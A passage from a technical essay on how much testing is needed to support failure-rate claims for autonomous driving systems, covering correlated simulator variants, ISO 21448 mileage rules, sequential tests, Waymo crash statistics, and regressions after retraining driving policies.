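independent ones. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies this formula to prompts generated from shared templates, but warns that putting the result into a formula for independent tests is only a rough approximation. It recommends a beta-binomial model, in which each cluster has its own failure probability, drawn from a Beta distribution. For the library of 10,000 passes, the two methods give these 95% bounds:

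| Intraclass correlation ρ | Equivalent independent runs | Bound from equivalent runs | Bound from beta-binomial model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |
| 0.01 | 5,025 | 0.0006 | 0.0004 |
| 0.1 | 917 | 0.0033 | 0.0013 |
| 0.5 | 198 | 0.015 | 0.006 |
| 1 | 100 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

The beta-binomial bounds are lower at intermediate correlations because a situation that causes failures in, say, a tenth of its variants would almost certainly cause at least one failure in 100 runs. The bounds also depend on the assumed shape of the distribution, which a developer would have to justify.

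ρ is harder to estimate than to use, because a record without failures can't show whether failures cluster. The developer might instead estimate the correlation of a measurement that varies from run to run, such as the smallest distance to another vehicle, but this can be quite different from the correlation of the failures. In an experiment on documents, *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) found that the same 1,000 rows of data were worth about 217 independent observations for estimating the median and about 621 for the 95th percentile.

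The correlation also depends on the driving system. *NeuroNCAP* (Ljungbergh, Tonderski and colleagues, 2024) tests driving systems in dangerous scenarios built from 14 recorded drives. In each scenario, another vehicle stands in the lane, approaches head-on or crosses from the side, and the simulator runs the scenario 100 times with small random changes to that vehicle's position, angle and speed. A simple rule-based system that brakes for objects ahead collided in 9.6% of the stationary runs and in every head-on and side run. If the three types have equal weight, scenario type accounts for about 86% of the variation in its outcomes. Without its additional collision-avoidance step, UniAD, a learned driving policy, collided in 88% of the stationary runs, 98% of the head-on runs and 80% of the side runs, and scenario type accounts for only about 6% of the variation. Differences between the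 recorded drives may add to either figure. A developer therefore can't measure ρ on one policy and assume that it holds for another.

*Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses this library to test monitors that predict when UniAD is about to collide. The 28,025 samples came from 2,439 runs, but all of them came from the same 14 drives, so the paper accounts for the clustering by resampling whole drives to calculate its margins of error. One monitor gave a dangerous plan a higher risk score than a safe one 78% of the time, with a 95% interval from 63% to 88%. Treating the samples as independent would have given an interval about one percentage point wide. Xiong and colleagues conclude that detecting smaller differences between monitors would take more drives.

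The same applies to a failure-rate claim. The library's standard evaluation in Ljungbergh and colleagues' study has 1,000 runs, 50 for each of 20 combinations of drive and scenario type. If a policy passed them all, treating each run as an independent test would give a 95% upper bound of 0.3% on its collision rate in such scenarios, while treating each drive as one test would give 19%. Neither figure would apply to ordinary traffic, because the researchers chose the drives and designed the scenarios by hand. To claim a failure probability below 1 in 1,000 without assuming anything about how the variants are correlated, a developer would need 2,995 independently drawn situations, however many variants of each the simulator can run.

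## Driving distance as the test: the ISO 21448 rule and the miles it requires

Road driving avoids the problem of near-identical variants, because traffic keeps producing new situations in roughly their natural proportions. Carmakers therefore test driver-assistance systems by driving them a long way and counting how often they do something wrong. ISO 21448, the international standard on the "safety of the intended functionality", includes a rule for how far to drive. The standard covers cars that do something dangerous although every component works as designed, for example because the radar registers a manhole cover as an obstacle. The rule is in an annex labelled "informative", so it is guidance rather than a requirement (ISO, 2022).

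### From rear-end collisions to a required distance

ISO's worked example is automatic emergency braking, which stops the car when its sensors detect an imminent collision. If the car brakes for no reason, the car behind may hit it. The standard's predecessor, ISO (2019), treats braking as unintended if it lasts more than 340 milliseconds when an attentive driver would see no need for it.

Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) reconstruct the calculation in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*. It starts from the rate at which human drivers cause rear-end collisions, which the public already tolerates. The braking system may not brake without cause more often than those collisions occur. If a country's cars travel M kilometres a year and have A rear-end collisions, the average distance between collisions is M/A. With invented figures of 600 billion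 km and 60,000 collisions, the limit would be one unintended braking per 10 million km. A manufacturer can add a safety factor to make the limit stricter.

ISO's rule then applies the zero-failure formula for continuous operation, with kilometres in place of hours. To show with 99% confidence that unintended braking occurs no more than once per 10 million km, the system must cover 46 million km without any.

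The test drives also have to resemble real use. ISO's 2019 example prescribes a simple operational profile, with 50% of the data from daytime, 35% from night and 15% from dusk, and with 5% each for fog, snow and heavy rain. (The weather shares add up to only 97%.)

Betschinske and colleagues point out that the limit is strict because many unintended brakings harm nobody. But it is also lenient, because emergency braking prevents only some of the collisions that humans cause. A system could therefore meet the limit and still cause more collisions than it prevents.

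ISO's 2019 example corrects for the first point with a simulation. One car follows another at the same speed, and the front car brakes without cause. The simulator draws the gap and the second driver's reaction time at random, then calculates the share of unintended brakings that end in a collision at each speed. If that share were one in five, the system would be allowed to brake without cause once in 2 million km, and the required distance would fall from 46 million km to 9.2 million.

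The current standard extends this to a chain of three probabilities: that the misbehaviour happens where it can do harm, that nobody can then control the situation, and that the result is severe. *Towards a Quantitative SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, 2023) objects that ISO treats these probabilities as known from field data and assumes that a single misbehaviour causes each harm. Its counterexample is a car behind a truck with sheets of ice on its roof. The car may fail to recognise the ice and follow too closely, and it may also swerve badly when the ice falls. The paper proposes adding up the risk over all the conditions that can trigger a misbehaviour. This requires knowing how often each condition occurs, which neither a test track nor a simulator can show.

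The chain is also less reliable for a car that drives itself continuously. Betschinske and colleagues note that such a system influences the situations it gets into, so probabilities measured on one system may be wrong for another.

### How much confidence the standard expects

Betschinske and colleagues write that ISO uses 67% confidence and that 99% would require 4.6 times the distance. The 67% is probably a slip for 63%, because the factor would be 4.2 at 67% and 4.6 at 63%. The 2019 text also supports 63%, because it states that the required distance at that confidence is the average distance between events at the limit.

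Either figure is low. The table applies the formula to the limit of one unintended braking in 10 million km.

| Confidence | Distance without an event | Chance that a system exactly at the limit passes | Chance that a system ten times better passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63% | 10 million km | 37% | 90% |
| 95% | 30 million km | 5% | 74% |
| 99% | 46 million km | 1% | 63% |

At 63% confidence, a system that brakes without cause twice as often as the limit allows still passes 14% of the time. The low confidence level helps manufacturers of good systems, because a higher one would fail many of those systems by chance, but it also means the test does little to screen out bad systems.

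According to Betschinske and colleagues, ISO 21448 requires a safety factor of at least 1 but leaves the confidence level open, so manufacturers don't have to use 63%. They may also set their own target by choosing among several principles, such as being at least as good as existing systems or preventing more harm than the system causes, and then finding a benchmark that suits the principle. Putze adds that they may even use a qualitative criterion. Two manufacturers can therefore both follow the standard and drive very different distances.

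For cars that let the driver stop watching the road in some conditions (level 3 automation), a draft of a related specification, ISO/TS 5083, suggests about as much test driving as for current systems that the driver must supervise (level 2). This is practical, but it does not use the calculation, which Betschinske and colleagues say would give an infeasible distance at higher levels of automation.

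If the system brakes without cause during the test, it has failed. Betschinske and colleagues would then have the manufacturer modify it, if the potential harm warrants this, and start a new test instead of extending the old one. Littlewood and Wright, whose formula the standard uses, warned that restarting from zero after an early failure may be too lenient, and ISO repeated the warning in 2019. In the braking example, one event raises the total distance needed for 99% confidence to 66 million km. If it happens after 5 million km, extending the test requires another 61 million km, while restarting requires 46 million.

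### Ten ways to drive less

In work funded by the car supplier Continental, Betschinske and colleagues looked for ways to reduce the test distance without weakening the safety claim. They rated each approach and describe their ratings as subjective.

| Approach | How it would shorten the drive | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Counting harm instead of every misbehaviour | Allows more unintended brakings if few cause injury | Usable now, if the probabilities allow for dependencies |
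| Splitting the misbehaviour into stages | Measures a frequent precursor, then how often it leads to the misbehaviour | Promising, but unsolved where data come from an older system |
| Credit for redundancy | Sets an easier target for each independent channel | Requires detailed knowledge of the system and of shared causes of failure |
| Lower confidence | Reduces the distance directly | A serious threat to validity unless well justified |
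| Sequential testing | Allows a decision at any point | Usable now; saves distance mainly when events occur |
| Bayesian statistics | Counts earlier knowledge as evidence | No accepted way to turn such knowledge into a prior |
| High-yield routes | Seeks out roads where failures are likelier, then corrects for the choice | Hypothetical for road tests |
| Extreme value analysis | Extrapolates from near misses to collisions | Very promising, but sensitive to the measure of a near miss |
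| Replaying recorded drives | Tests new software on old sensor data | No validated method when the sensors change |
| Scenario-based testing | Replaces miles with selected encounters | No accepted coverage threshold, and no proven saving |

They conclude that no approach can fully replace road driving. They are most interested in the two approaches based on precursors, which also help engineers understand how the system works.

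The second row concerns an emergency braking system, which brakes without cause only after falsely predicting a collision. Most false predictions don't lead to braking. Suppose the manufacturer wants to show at most one false prediction per 10,000 km and at most one unintended braking per 1,000 false predictions. Together these give the limit of one unintended braking per 10 million km. The manufacturer can split the accepted error of 1% equally between the two claims.

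A record of 12 false predictions in 242,000 km would establish the first claim. But the second claim needs 5,296 false predictions with no braking, and a car that makes one false prediction every 10,000 km would have to drive 53 million km to collect them, which is further than the original test. Betschinske and colleagues also found in simulations that road data alone do not remove the need for the extra samples. They suggest running the new software on recordings from earlier vehicles, which helps only if the manufacturer can show that the old recordings produce the same mix of false predictions.

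Choosing a different Bayesian prior can shorten the required test distance, but the choice is hard to justify. For 99% confidence, the braking system must be driven 46 million km with the uniform prior but only 33 million km with Jeffreys' prior, though both are meant to represent ignorance. Betschinske and colleagues recommend the uniform prior until someone finds a standard way to justify another.

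### Wald's sequential test

A fixed-length test requires more driving even after the answer is clear, and its error guarantee no longer holds if testers extend it. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, published in 1945, solves both problems by specifying in advance what testers will do after any possible series of results.

The testers choose two systems to compare. One is just at the limit, with an average distance θ₀ between events. The other is a good system, with a longer average distance θ₁. After k events in d kilometres, they calculate how many times more probable this record would be for the good system:

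(θ₀/θ₁)^k × e^(d(1/θ₀ − 1/θ₁)).

Every kilometre without an event raises the ratio, and every event lowers it. The testers accept the system when the ratio reaches (1 − β)/α and reject it when the ratio falls to β/(1 − α). Here α is the accepted chance of passing a system at the limit, and β is the accepted chance of rejecting the good one. In between, they keep driving. Solved for distance, the test accepts the system at

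d = (k ln(θ₁/θ₀) + ln((1 − β)/α)) / (1/θ₀ − 1/θ₁).

The rejection distance has the same form, with −ln((1 − α)/β) in place of the second logarithm.

For example, the limit could be one unintended braking in 10 million km, and a good system could have one in 100 million km. With α = 1% and β = 10%, the test accepts the system when the ratio reaches 90 and rejects it when the ratio falls to about 0.1.

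| Unintended brakings so far | Reject if the latest came before | Accept at |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 50.0 million km |
| 1 | 0.1 million km | 75.6 million km |
| 2 | 25.7 million km | 101.2 million km |
| 3 | 51.3 million km | 126.7 million km |

If the first event occurs at 20 million km, testing continues, and the system passes at 75.6 million km if there are no more events. A second event at 24 million km would end the test with a rejection. If it occurred at 40 million km instead, testing would continue, and the distance required to pass would rise to 101.2 million km.

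The good system passes this test about 96% of the time and drives 63 million km on average. A fixed test would have to allow two events in 84 million km to pass the good system nearly as often. The zero-failure test is shorter, at 46 million km, but rejects the good system 37% of the time.

The sequential test saves distance on average and lets testers look at the results whenever they like, but it doesn't lower the minimum distance. Betschinske and colleagues compare the zero-failure distance with the distance at which the sequential test accepts after one event. They calculate that at 1% error, the sequential test's distance could be shorter only if β exceeded about 92%, which means the test would reject nearly all good systems.

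Even that saving is an illusion. Wald's limits are approximations, and with such a large β they become poor ones. At the point where the saving begins, the test would accept a system after 26.5 million km without an event, and a system at the limit gets that far 7% of the time. Any test that accepts before 46 million km must have a true error above 1%, because a system at the limit has more than a 1% chance of covering a shorter distance without an event. (In the worked example, the true error is about 1.1%.)

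The guarantee also depends on which two systems the test compares: both must be at the limit or better. Betschinske and colleagues criticise an earlier proposal for driver-assistance tests that compared a barely acceptable system with a worse one. That test reaches a decision sooner, but it can too often pass a system slightly worse than the limit. The guarantee also applies only to a system that stays the same, so a manufacturer who repairs the software after each event cannot simply continue along the table.

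### From braking to driverless cars

A driverless car can cause every kind of crash, including fatal ones, and human drivers rarely have fatal crashes. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, calculated what this means for testing. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive

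ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) = 275 million miles

without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years. At 99% confidence the distance is 423 million miles, and at ISO's 63% it is 92 million.

This is the minimum, and it assumes the fleet has no fatal crashes. Kalra and Paddock also asked how far a fleet would have to drive to measure its fatality rate to within 20%. The estimate requires about 96 deaths, which at the human rate means 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. A fleet whose true fatality rate was 20% below that of human drivers would need about 5 billion miles for an even chance of showing any improvement at 95% confidence.

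Testing against the rates of less serious events takes far fewer miles. At the rates Kalra and Paddock use, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, the zero-failure distances are 3.9 million and 1.6 million miles. But no fleet is likely to drive that far without a crash, and the benchmark rates are uncertain. They cite an estimate that official figures miss 25% of injuries and 60% of crashes.

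"Driving to Safety" concluded that developers could not prove safety by test driving before release, at least for deaths and injuries. Google's fleet had by then driven 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode over six years, with 11 crashes. That was too few miles to compare its injury rate with that of human drivers.

### What earlier evidence can save

RAND's calculation leaves out anything a developer learned before the cars reached the road, but conservative Bayesian inference can include it. Zhao and colleagues report in their survey that work published from 2019 on applied this method to road mileage, and that prior knowledge could help without making the claim too optimistic.

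The worst-case formula from the reactor software shows how much simulations and track tests might reduce the miles required. Suppose they make an assessor 75% sure that a car's fatality rate is at most a tenth of the human rate. The assessor then needs 188 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that the car is no worse than human drivers, compared with 275 million in RAND's calculation. An assessor who starts out 90% sure needs 76 million. One who starts out 50% sure needs 300 million, more than RAND's figure, because the worst-case prior is so pessimistic.

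These savings are modest for such strong beliefs, which someone has to justify. If an assessor also doubts that the miles are independent, their confidence will have the same upper limit as in the reactor example.

Reliability growth models instead extrapolate from a falling failure rate. Engineers have fitted them to data up to 2019 on how often Waymo's cars handed control back to a human. Zhao and colleagues report that the predictions depended on the model chosen, and they prefer conservative Bayesian inference for claims of very high reliability.

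### What 271 million driverless miles can settle

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has nearly reached RAND's distance. According to *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (Loupia, 2026), Waymo's cars had driven 271 million miles without a human driver by September 2026. They drove most of those miles in the robotaxi service that the test was supposed to precede, so the result can justify continuing the service but came too late to justify starting it.

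Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) quotes Waymo's main result, 841 fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had. Together, the 841 and the 82% imply about 1,026 such crashes for human drivers and about 185 for Waymo's cars. That is enough crashes that chance matters little. If they were independent and the human rate were known exactly, the 95% interval for the reduction would run from about 79% to 85%.

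The choice of human benchmark can now change the result much more than chance can. Waymo's figures imply 3.8 injury crashes per million miles for human drivers, about five times the national rate of reported injuries that Kalra and Paddock used. Waymo's own rate of 0.68 is only slightly below that national rate. A fair benchmark would probably be higher than the national rate, because robotaxis drive mostly in cities, many injuries go unreported, and a crash between two cars counts against both.

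An outside study therefore adds more than another 50 million miles from the company would. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, compared the crash rates of Waymo and human drivers over roughly that distance. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. That implies about 64 Waymo crashes, which puts the reduction between 60% and 76% on the same assumptions.

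The average may hide differences between places. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) singles out Austin as an exception. When a fleet expands into new cities, its operational profile changes, and its old crash rate may not hold there. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, objects to the comparison itself, because crash data for driverless cars are much harder to sort through than crash data for human drivers.

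There is less evidence on serious crashes. Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) reports a larger reduction for these than for injury crashes overall. But if serious crashes are a subset of the 1,026 expected injury crashes, a 95% reduction leaves at most about 50, and probably far fewer. Waymo still very likely has a large advantage over human drivers, but the exact size is uncertain.

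Whether the fleet has a lower death rate than human drivers is still unsettled. At the national rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271 million miles, so the answer depends on whether the fleet's record contains none, one or two.

| Deaths in the record | Miles needed for 95% confidence | Confidence after 271 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million | 95% |
| 1 | 435 million | 79% |
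| 2 | 578 million | 57% |
| 3 | 711 million | 34% |

A fleet five times safer than human drivers would still have a 45% chance of at least one death over this distance. The comparison with human drivers also puts the fleet at a disadvantage, because the fleet's count includes every death in a crash involving one of its cars, whoever was at fault, while the national rate divides all deaths by the miles driven by all vehicles. Measuring the fatality rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, more than thirty times what the fleet has driven.

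All of these intervals are calculated as if one unchanging system had driven all the miles. Zhao and colleagues warn that software updates and changing surroundings may make the assumption of a constant failure rate false, although they think it can still be a useful approximation.

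## A changed driving policy: how much old evidence still counts

Driving software changes often, and after each change someone has to decide how much of the old version's record still counts. The reactor's developers would have faced this question after repairing a fault. The question is harder for developers of learned policies, who face it after every round of training. An engineer who repairs hand-written code usually changes a few lines and can often work out which inputs reach them. A learned policy's behaviour depends on thousands or millions of numerical weights, most of which affect its output in almost every situation. Training it to handle one situation better therefore changes weights it also uses in others, so it may start to fail in situations it used to handle.

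### Ten versions of one small policy

In *A Closed-Loop Evaluation of Capability Loss and Recovery in Compressed Driving Policies*, Irfan, Khatim and Arief (2026) followed one policy through the steps that manufacturers use to fit a network onto a cheap onboard computer. The policy drives a small car in Gym-Duckietown, a simple simulator. Other software first reduces the camera images to 29 numbers, such as the distance to a stop line. A network with 73,986 parameters turns these numbers into speed and steering commands, and only this network differed between versions of the policy.

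Each version drove five tasks: lane following on a small loop, lane following on a larger loop, crossing pedestrians, a stop sign, and pedestrians together with a stop sign. It drove each task eight times with the same eight random seeds, so the ten versions made 400 drives in total. To pass a task, a version had to meet every requirement on a list that included limits on collisions, lane departures and stop violations, and it could not do worse than the original by more than a set margin. Irfan and colleagues fixed these limits before they saw any results.

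They first pruned the network by deleting its least important units, then retrained it to imitate the original's commands. Finally, they stored its weights less precisely, as 8-bit integers or 16-bit numbers.

| Version | Tasks passed | Main failure |
|---|---|---|
| Pruned to 6,210 parameters | None | Left its lane; ran the stop sign |
| Pruned, retrained on the hardest task only | The two with a stop sign | Completed no drive in the other three |
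| Pruned, retrained on all five tasks | All five | – |
| The same, converted to 8-bit | The three without a stop sign | Stopped at the line and never restarted |
| The same, retrained for 8-bit | The three without a stop sign | Drove through the stop line |
| The same, converted to 16-bit | All five | – |
| Original, converted to 8-bit without pruning | All five | – |

Irfan and colleagues retrained two pruned versions of the network at full precision, varying only the situations used for retraining. The version retrained on the hardest task completed every drive with a stop sign but could no longer follow a lane around a small loop. Before retraining, the pruned network had completed three of eight drives on that loop.

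The 8-bit conversion involved no training, yet it cut the number of completed stop-sign drives from eight to three. A tester who only compared each version's commands with the original's could have missed this drop. By that measure, the version that drove through the stop line looked better than the one that stalled, and the unpruned 8-bit version looked unacceptable even though it passed every task.

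The failures in this experiment are more convincing than the passes. Even a task with eight successes in eight drives has a 95% upper bound of 31% on its failure probability, and the experiment used the same five tasks for training and testing. Irfan and colleagues also warn that their findings may not transfer to larger networks.

### Regressions in larger models

Larger models can also break after a small change. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine*, retrained the perception network of an end-to-end driving system, changing only the random starting weights. The new network recognised the scene about as accurately as the old one, but connecting it to the unchanged driving policy cut the system's score in a simulated merge into dense traffic from 98.6 to 34.9. The policy had learned to use the old network's internal signals, and the new network encoded the same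 information differently. Retraining the policy raised the score to 99.1.

An average score can improve while performance in some situations gets worse. In *CriticalScenes*, Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang (2026) trained the end-to-end policy UniAD on 100 artificial near-collisions and then tested it on NeuroNCAP, the benchmark built from 14 recorded drives. The overall collision rate fell from 66.7% to 65.2%. The rate fell by 10 percentage points for collisions with stationary vehicles, but rose by 3.8 points for head-on collisions and 1.6 points for side collisions. With so few recorded drives, chance could explain the two increases.

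Counts of individual cases give clearer evidence. *DriveAnchor* (2026) compares a learned planner before and after further training on 21,082 simulated cases. The new version passed 969 cases that the old one had failed, and failed 754 that the old one had passed. The net gain of 215 is too large to be chance if the cases are independent, but the new version still failed about 8% of the cases that the old one had passed. The old version passed fewer than half the cases, so they were harder, or judged more strictly, than ordinary driving, where regressions are probably rarer. Even so, if the target is one failure in 1,000, regressions in 0.1% of cases would use up the whole allowance.

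*ContinualDrive* (2026) put driving planners through seven updates, each training them on one group of scenarios, and they lost more passes than they gained. Over 12 such series of updates, a planner called PlanTF lost 146 passes and gained 56, and another, Diffusion Planner, lost 107 and gained 23. Some of the changes were in scenarios outside the group being trained on.

### Starting again

The simplest response is to discard the old record and repeat the whole test, as the reactor's regulator proposed. *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) notes that the generally recommended statistical methods require this after any change to the system or its environment. It may be practical to repeat 4,603 simulator runs, but not to drive another 275 million road miles for every software update.

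Rerunning the old scenarios and looking for regressions may seem cheaper. The new version can fail either where the old one also failed or where the old one passed, so

p(new) ≤ p(old) + f,

where f is the probability of a situation that the old version passes and the new one fails. But showing that f is below 0.001 with 99% confidence takes about 4,600 runs without a regression, as many as testing the new version directly. Developers could save runs if they knew in advance where the two versions behave differently. Comparing their commands on recorded data is an obvious way to find out, but the stop-line results show how misleading that can be.

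### Arguing that the new version is no worse

Regulators sometimes accept a comparison with an existing system. French railway law requires a changed system to be at least as safe as before, and American regulators have a simplified approval process for medical devices that are "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) calculates how much such a comparison adds to the evidence from testing.

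Littlewood and colleagues assume that the old and new systems meet the same requirements in the same environment, and that the new one passes a series of independent tests. The assessor states a probability c that the new system's probability of failure on demand (pfd) is no higher than the old one's, and states what is known about the old pfd. Littlewood and colleagues then use conservative Bayesian inference to find the new system's worst-case expected pfd, which is the worst-case chance that it fails on the next demand.

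Suppose the assessor is 99% sure that the old pfd is at most 0.001, and 90% sure that the new system is no worse. Before any tests, the worst-case expected pfd is 0.11, because the two doubts could add up to an 11% chance that the new system always fails. Ten passed tests lower it to 0.005 and a thousand lower it to 0.00104, but no number of passes can bring it below 0.001, because the old pfd could be exactly 0.001 and the new system could be just as bad.

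To go further, the assessor needs either a full probability distribution for the old pfd or some belief that the old system has no faults, which nobody can expect of a learned policy. Even a full distribution may not help much. In one example, where the assessor is 90% confident that the new system is no worse than the old one, the new system needs 100,000 passes to reach an expected pfd of 0.000114. The zero-failure formula gives 99% confidence in the same figure after 40,394 passes. An expected pfd and a confidence bound are not quite the same claim, but the assessor's doubt about the change clearly adds more tests here than the old evidence removes. If the assessor were certain that the new system was no worse, 100,000 passes would support a pfd of 0.000026, for which the zero-failure formula requires about 175,000.

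Littlewood and colleagues show that such an assessor would be too optimistic in using the old system's distribution as the prior for the new one. In the last example, that prior gives an expected pfd of 0.000009, about a third of the worst case. The worst case is higher because the change may have helped only if the old system was bad, and then just enough for the new one to pass the test.

### When old experience transfers

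*Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) extended the argument to confidence that the failure probability is below a given limit. Oddly, in its results, confidence in the new system can rise and then fall as the old system's failure-free record grows. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues explain that the better the old system turns out to be, the harder it is for a replacement to be no worse.

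Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues remove this effect with a stronger assumption, which they call unconditional improvement. The assessor must believe, with probability φ, that the new version is no worse whatever the old version's true failure probability. The assessor also needs some prior confidence that each version meets a limit ε stricter than the target b. If the old version has a practically unlimited record without failures and the new one has passed n tests, confidence that the new one meets the target is at least

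φ(1 − ε)^n / (φ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − φ)(1 − b)^n).

With b = 0.001 and ε = 0.0001, reaching 99% confidence takes no passes if φ is already 99%, 2,663 if φ is 90%, and 5,103 if φ is 50%. The old record therefore saves testing only if the assessor has good reasons for a high φ.

Adding a safety monitor to an otherwise unchanged system can give reasons to believe that the new system is at least as safe as the old one. If the monitor only ever prevents failures, the new system fails in a subset of the situations in which the old one failed, and the remaining doubt is whether the design or analysis contains mistakes. Retraining gives no such guarantee, as the 754 regressions in *DriveAnchor* show. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues also caution that a change made to improve performance need not improve safety. Developers who add an independent emergency brake to an unchanged policy might be able to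 argue for unconditional improvement, but those who retrain the policy would need another argument.

### Choosing among fifty candidates

Developers usually save a network many times during training, try several settings and keep the version that drives best. Suppose that 50 candidates are each exactly at the target of 0.001, and that each takes its own independent test of 4,603 runs. Each has a 1% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one passes is

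1 − 0.99^50 = 39%.

A developer who releases a candidate that passed and reports "99% confidence" is ignoring the other 49 attempts.

Researchers often choose versions by their test results. *ScenePilot* (2026) describes training a policy for 500 rounds, evaluating the saved versions every 50 rounds after the first 100, and reporting the best. This is sensible because too much training can teach the car simply to stop. In *MindDrive* (2025), the success rate fell from 55% to 45% when training continued past the best point. But the best of several scores tends to overstate that version's true success rate. If nine versions each have a true success rate of 50%, and each drives 100 independent runs, the best score will average about 57%.

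Theocharous and colleagues report that their training cut the collision rate of another policy, SparseDrive, from 52.7% to 28.2%. They used the version saved after the second of five rounds, which had the best closed-loop performance. NeuroNCAP was their only closed-loop benchmark, so 28.2% is probably a little too low, but picking the best of five versions can hardly explain a fall as large as 24.5 points.

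The simplest correction is to divide the allowed error by the number of candidates. With 50 candidates, each may have an error of 0.02%, and the required test length is

ln 0.0002 / ln 0.999 = 8,513 runs.

The overall error then stays below 1%, even if the candidates are near copies of one another or share the same scenarios. Each test is 85% longer than before, and testing all 50 candidates takes about 426,000 runs.

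Choosing a candidate on one set of scenarios and then giving only that candidate the 4,603-run test on new ones takes much less testing. The developers can choose however they like, because the final test doesn't reuse the results that guided the choice. But if the candidate fails and they submit another, the chance of error starts to add up again. They can allow for this by giving the first attempt half of the allowed 1%, the second a quarter, the third an eighth, and so on. The first three tests then take 5,296, 5,989 and 6,682 runs on fresh scenarios. Each further attempt needs a test about 693 runs longer than the last, and the total chance of error never exceeds 1%, however many versions the developers submit.

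### Scenarios the policy has trained on

When a policy fails a scenario, its developers will want to train on that scenario. The new version will then probably pass, whether it has learned to handle a whole class of similar situations or only that one scenario, which will almost never recur exactly. Passing is therefore little evidence of a lower failure rate. In the extreme case, a policy that has memorised all 4,603 test scenarios passes the test whatever its failure rate on the road.

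Scenarios that the developers did not train on still provide some evidence about the new version. Suppose the old version failed one of 4,603 scenarios drawn from the operational profile, and the new version, trained on that scenario alone, passes them all. The other 4,602 passes limit the probability of a regression, f, to 0.0010 with 99% confidence. But the new version might retain nearly all of the old version's failures, and one failure in 4,603 scenarios limits their probability only to 0.0014, also with 99% confidence. Adding the two limits gives a failure probability of at most 0.0024 for the new version, with 98% confidence. Passing 4,603 fresh scenarios would support a limit of 0.001 with 99% confidence.

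A test that merely resembles the training can also mislead. Irfan and colleagues retrained a pruned policy on the hardest task, and a tester who had only the two stop-sign tasks would have accepted it.

Variants of a known failure can at least show whether the policy learned to handle more than the original scenario. *Bug2Scenario* (2026) presents a way to generate such variants while preserving the cause of the failure. After an update, engineers rerun them to see whether the problem persists, weakens or disappears. This works only if the developers have not also trained the policy on the variants. The results don't give an overall failure rate, because all the variants are based on one known fault.

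To apply the expression (1 − p)^n again after the policy changes, testers need a sealed test set, which they draw from the operational profile and keep from the developers until the new version is final. The policy cannot have adapted to these scenarios, so the expression holds however the developers trained it. The set must not contain close variants that the developers created from training scenarios. Theocharous and colleagues prevent this by keeping all variants of a recorded scene on the same side of the split between training and evaluation. A sealed set does not correct a wrong operational profile, an unreliable oracle or an unrealistic simulator.

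Once developers have seen a failure from the sealed set and trained on it, the testers have to draw a new set. They can reuse a set if they report only that a version failed, not where or how often, and stop at the first version that passes. The set must then be large enough for the planned number of attempts. A sealed set of 8,513 scenarios could serve up to 50 successive versions with a total error of 1%, but the developers would have to improve each version without knowing why the last one failed.

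## Stopping when no new kinds of scenario appear

A retrained policy needs new tests, but retraining does not change the traffic around it, so developers can reuse what they have learned about the kinds of situation that occur on the road. Under some stopping rules, they add to this knowledge until further work reveals no new kinds of situation.

### Scenario types as coupons

In *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019) split the decision to stop into two questions. The first is whether the testers know every scenario type that occurs in traffic, where a scenario type is a class of situations such as "cut-in" or "emergency braking". The second is whether they have tested each type enough. Their method addresses only the first question.

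They use the coupon collector's problem as a model. Someone who collects pictures of football players gets them one at a time, at random, and wants to know how many draws it will take to complete the set. Here each scenario type is a picture, and each scenario in a recording of real driving is one draw.

Unlike the collector, the testers don't know how many types there are. Hauer and colleagues therefore add an imaginary type that nobody has seen, give it a probability such as 0.0001, and scale the other probabilities down so that they all still sum to 1. A computer then draws types at random until each has appeared at least once, and repeats this many times. The required amount of data is the number of draws that is enough to complete 99% of these simulated collections. If the real recording is longer than that and no new type has appeared, the testers can stop collecting.

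In one example, a motorway recording contains 50,000 scenarios of 45 types. A hypothetical type with a probability of 0.0001 requires 46,561 scenarios, so the testers can stop. Lowering that probability to 0.00001 raises the requirement to 512,982, so they have to continue. The study gives no distances. If a scenario lasted one minute on average, the two requirements would be about 780 and 8,550 hours of driving.

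| Probability of the imaginary type | Scenarios required, 45 motorway types | Scenarios required, 30 city types | Zero-failure formula, 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 4,594 | 62,250 | 4,603 |
| 0.0001 | 46,561 | 63,862 | 46,050 |
| 0.00001 | 512,982 | 458,658 | 460,515 |

When the imaginary type is much rarer than all the others, the others have nearly always appeared by the time it does. The simulation then reproduces the zero-failure formula, with "a new type appears" in place of "the system fails". The last motorway figure is 11% too high, as if the simulation had used a probability of 0.000009. The city figures are higher in the first two rows because fifteen of the known types are also rare, and the simulation does not stop until all of them have appeared.

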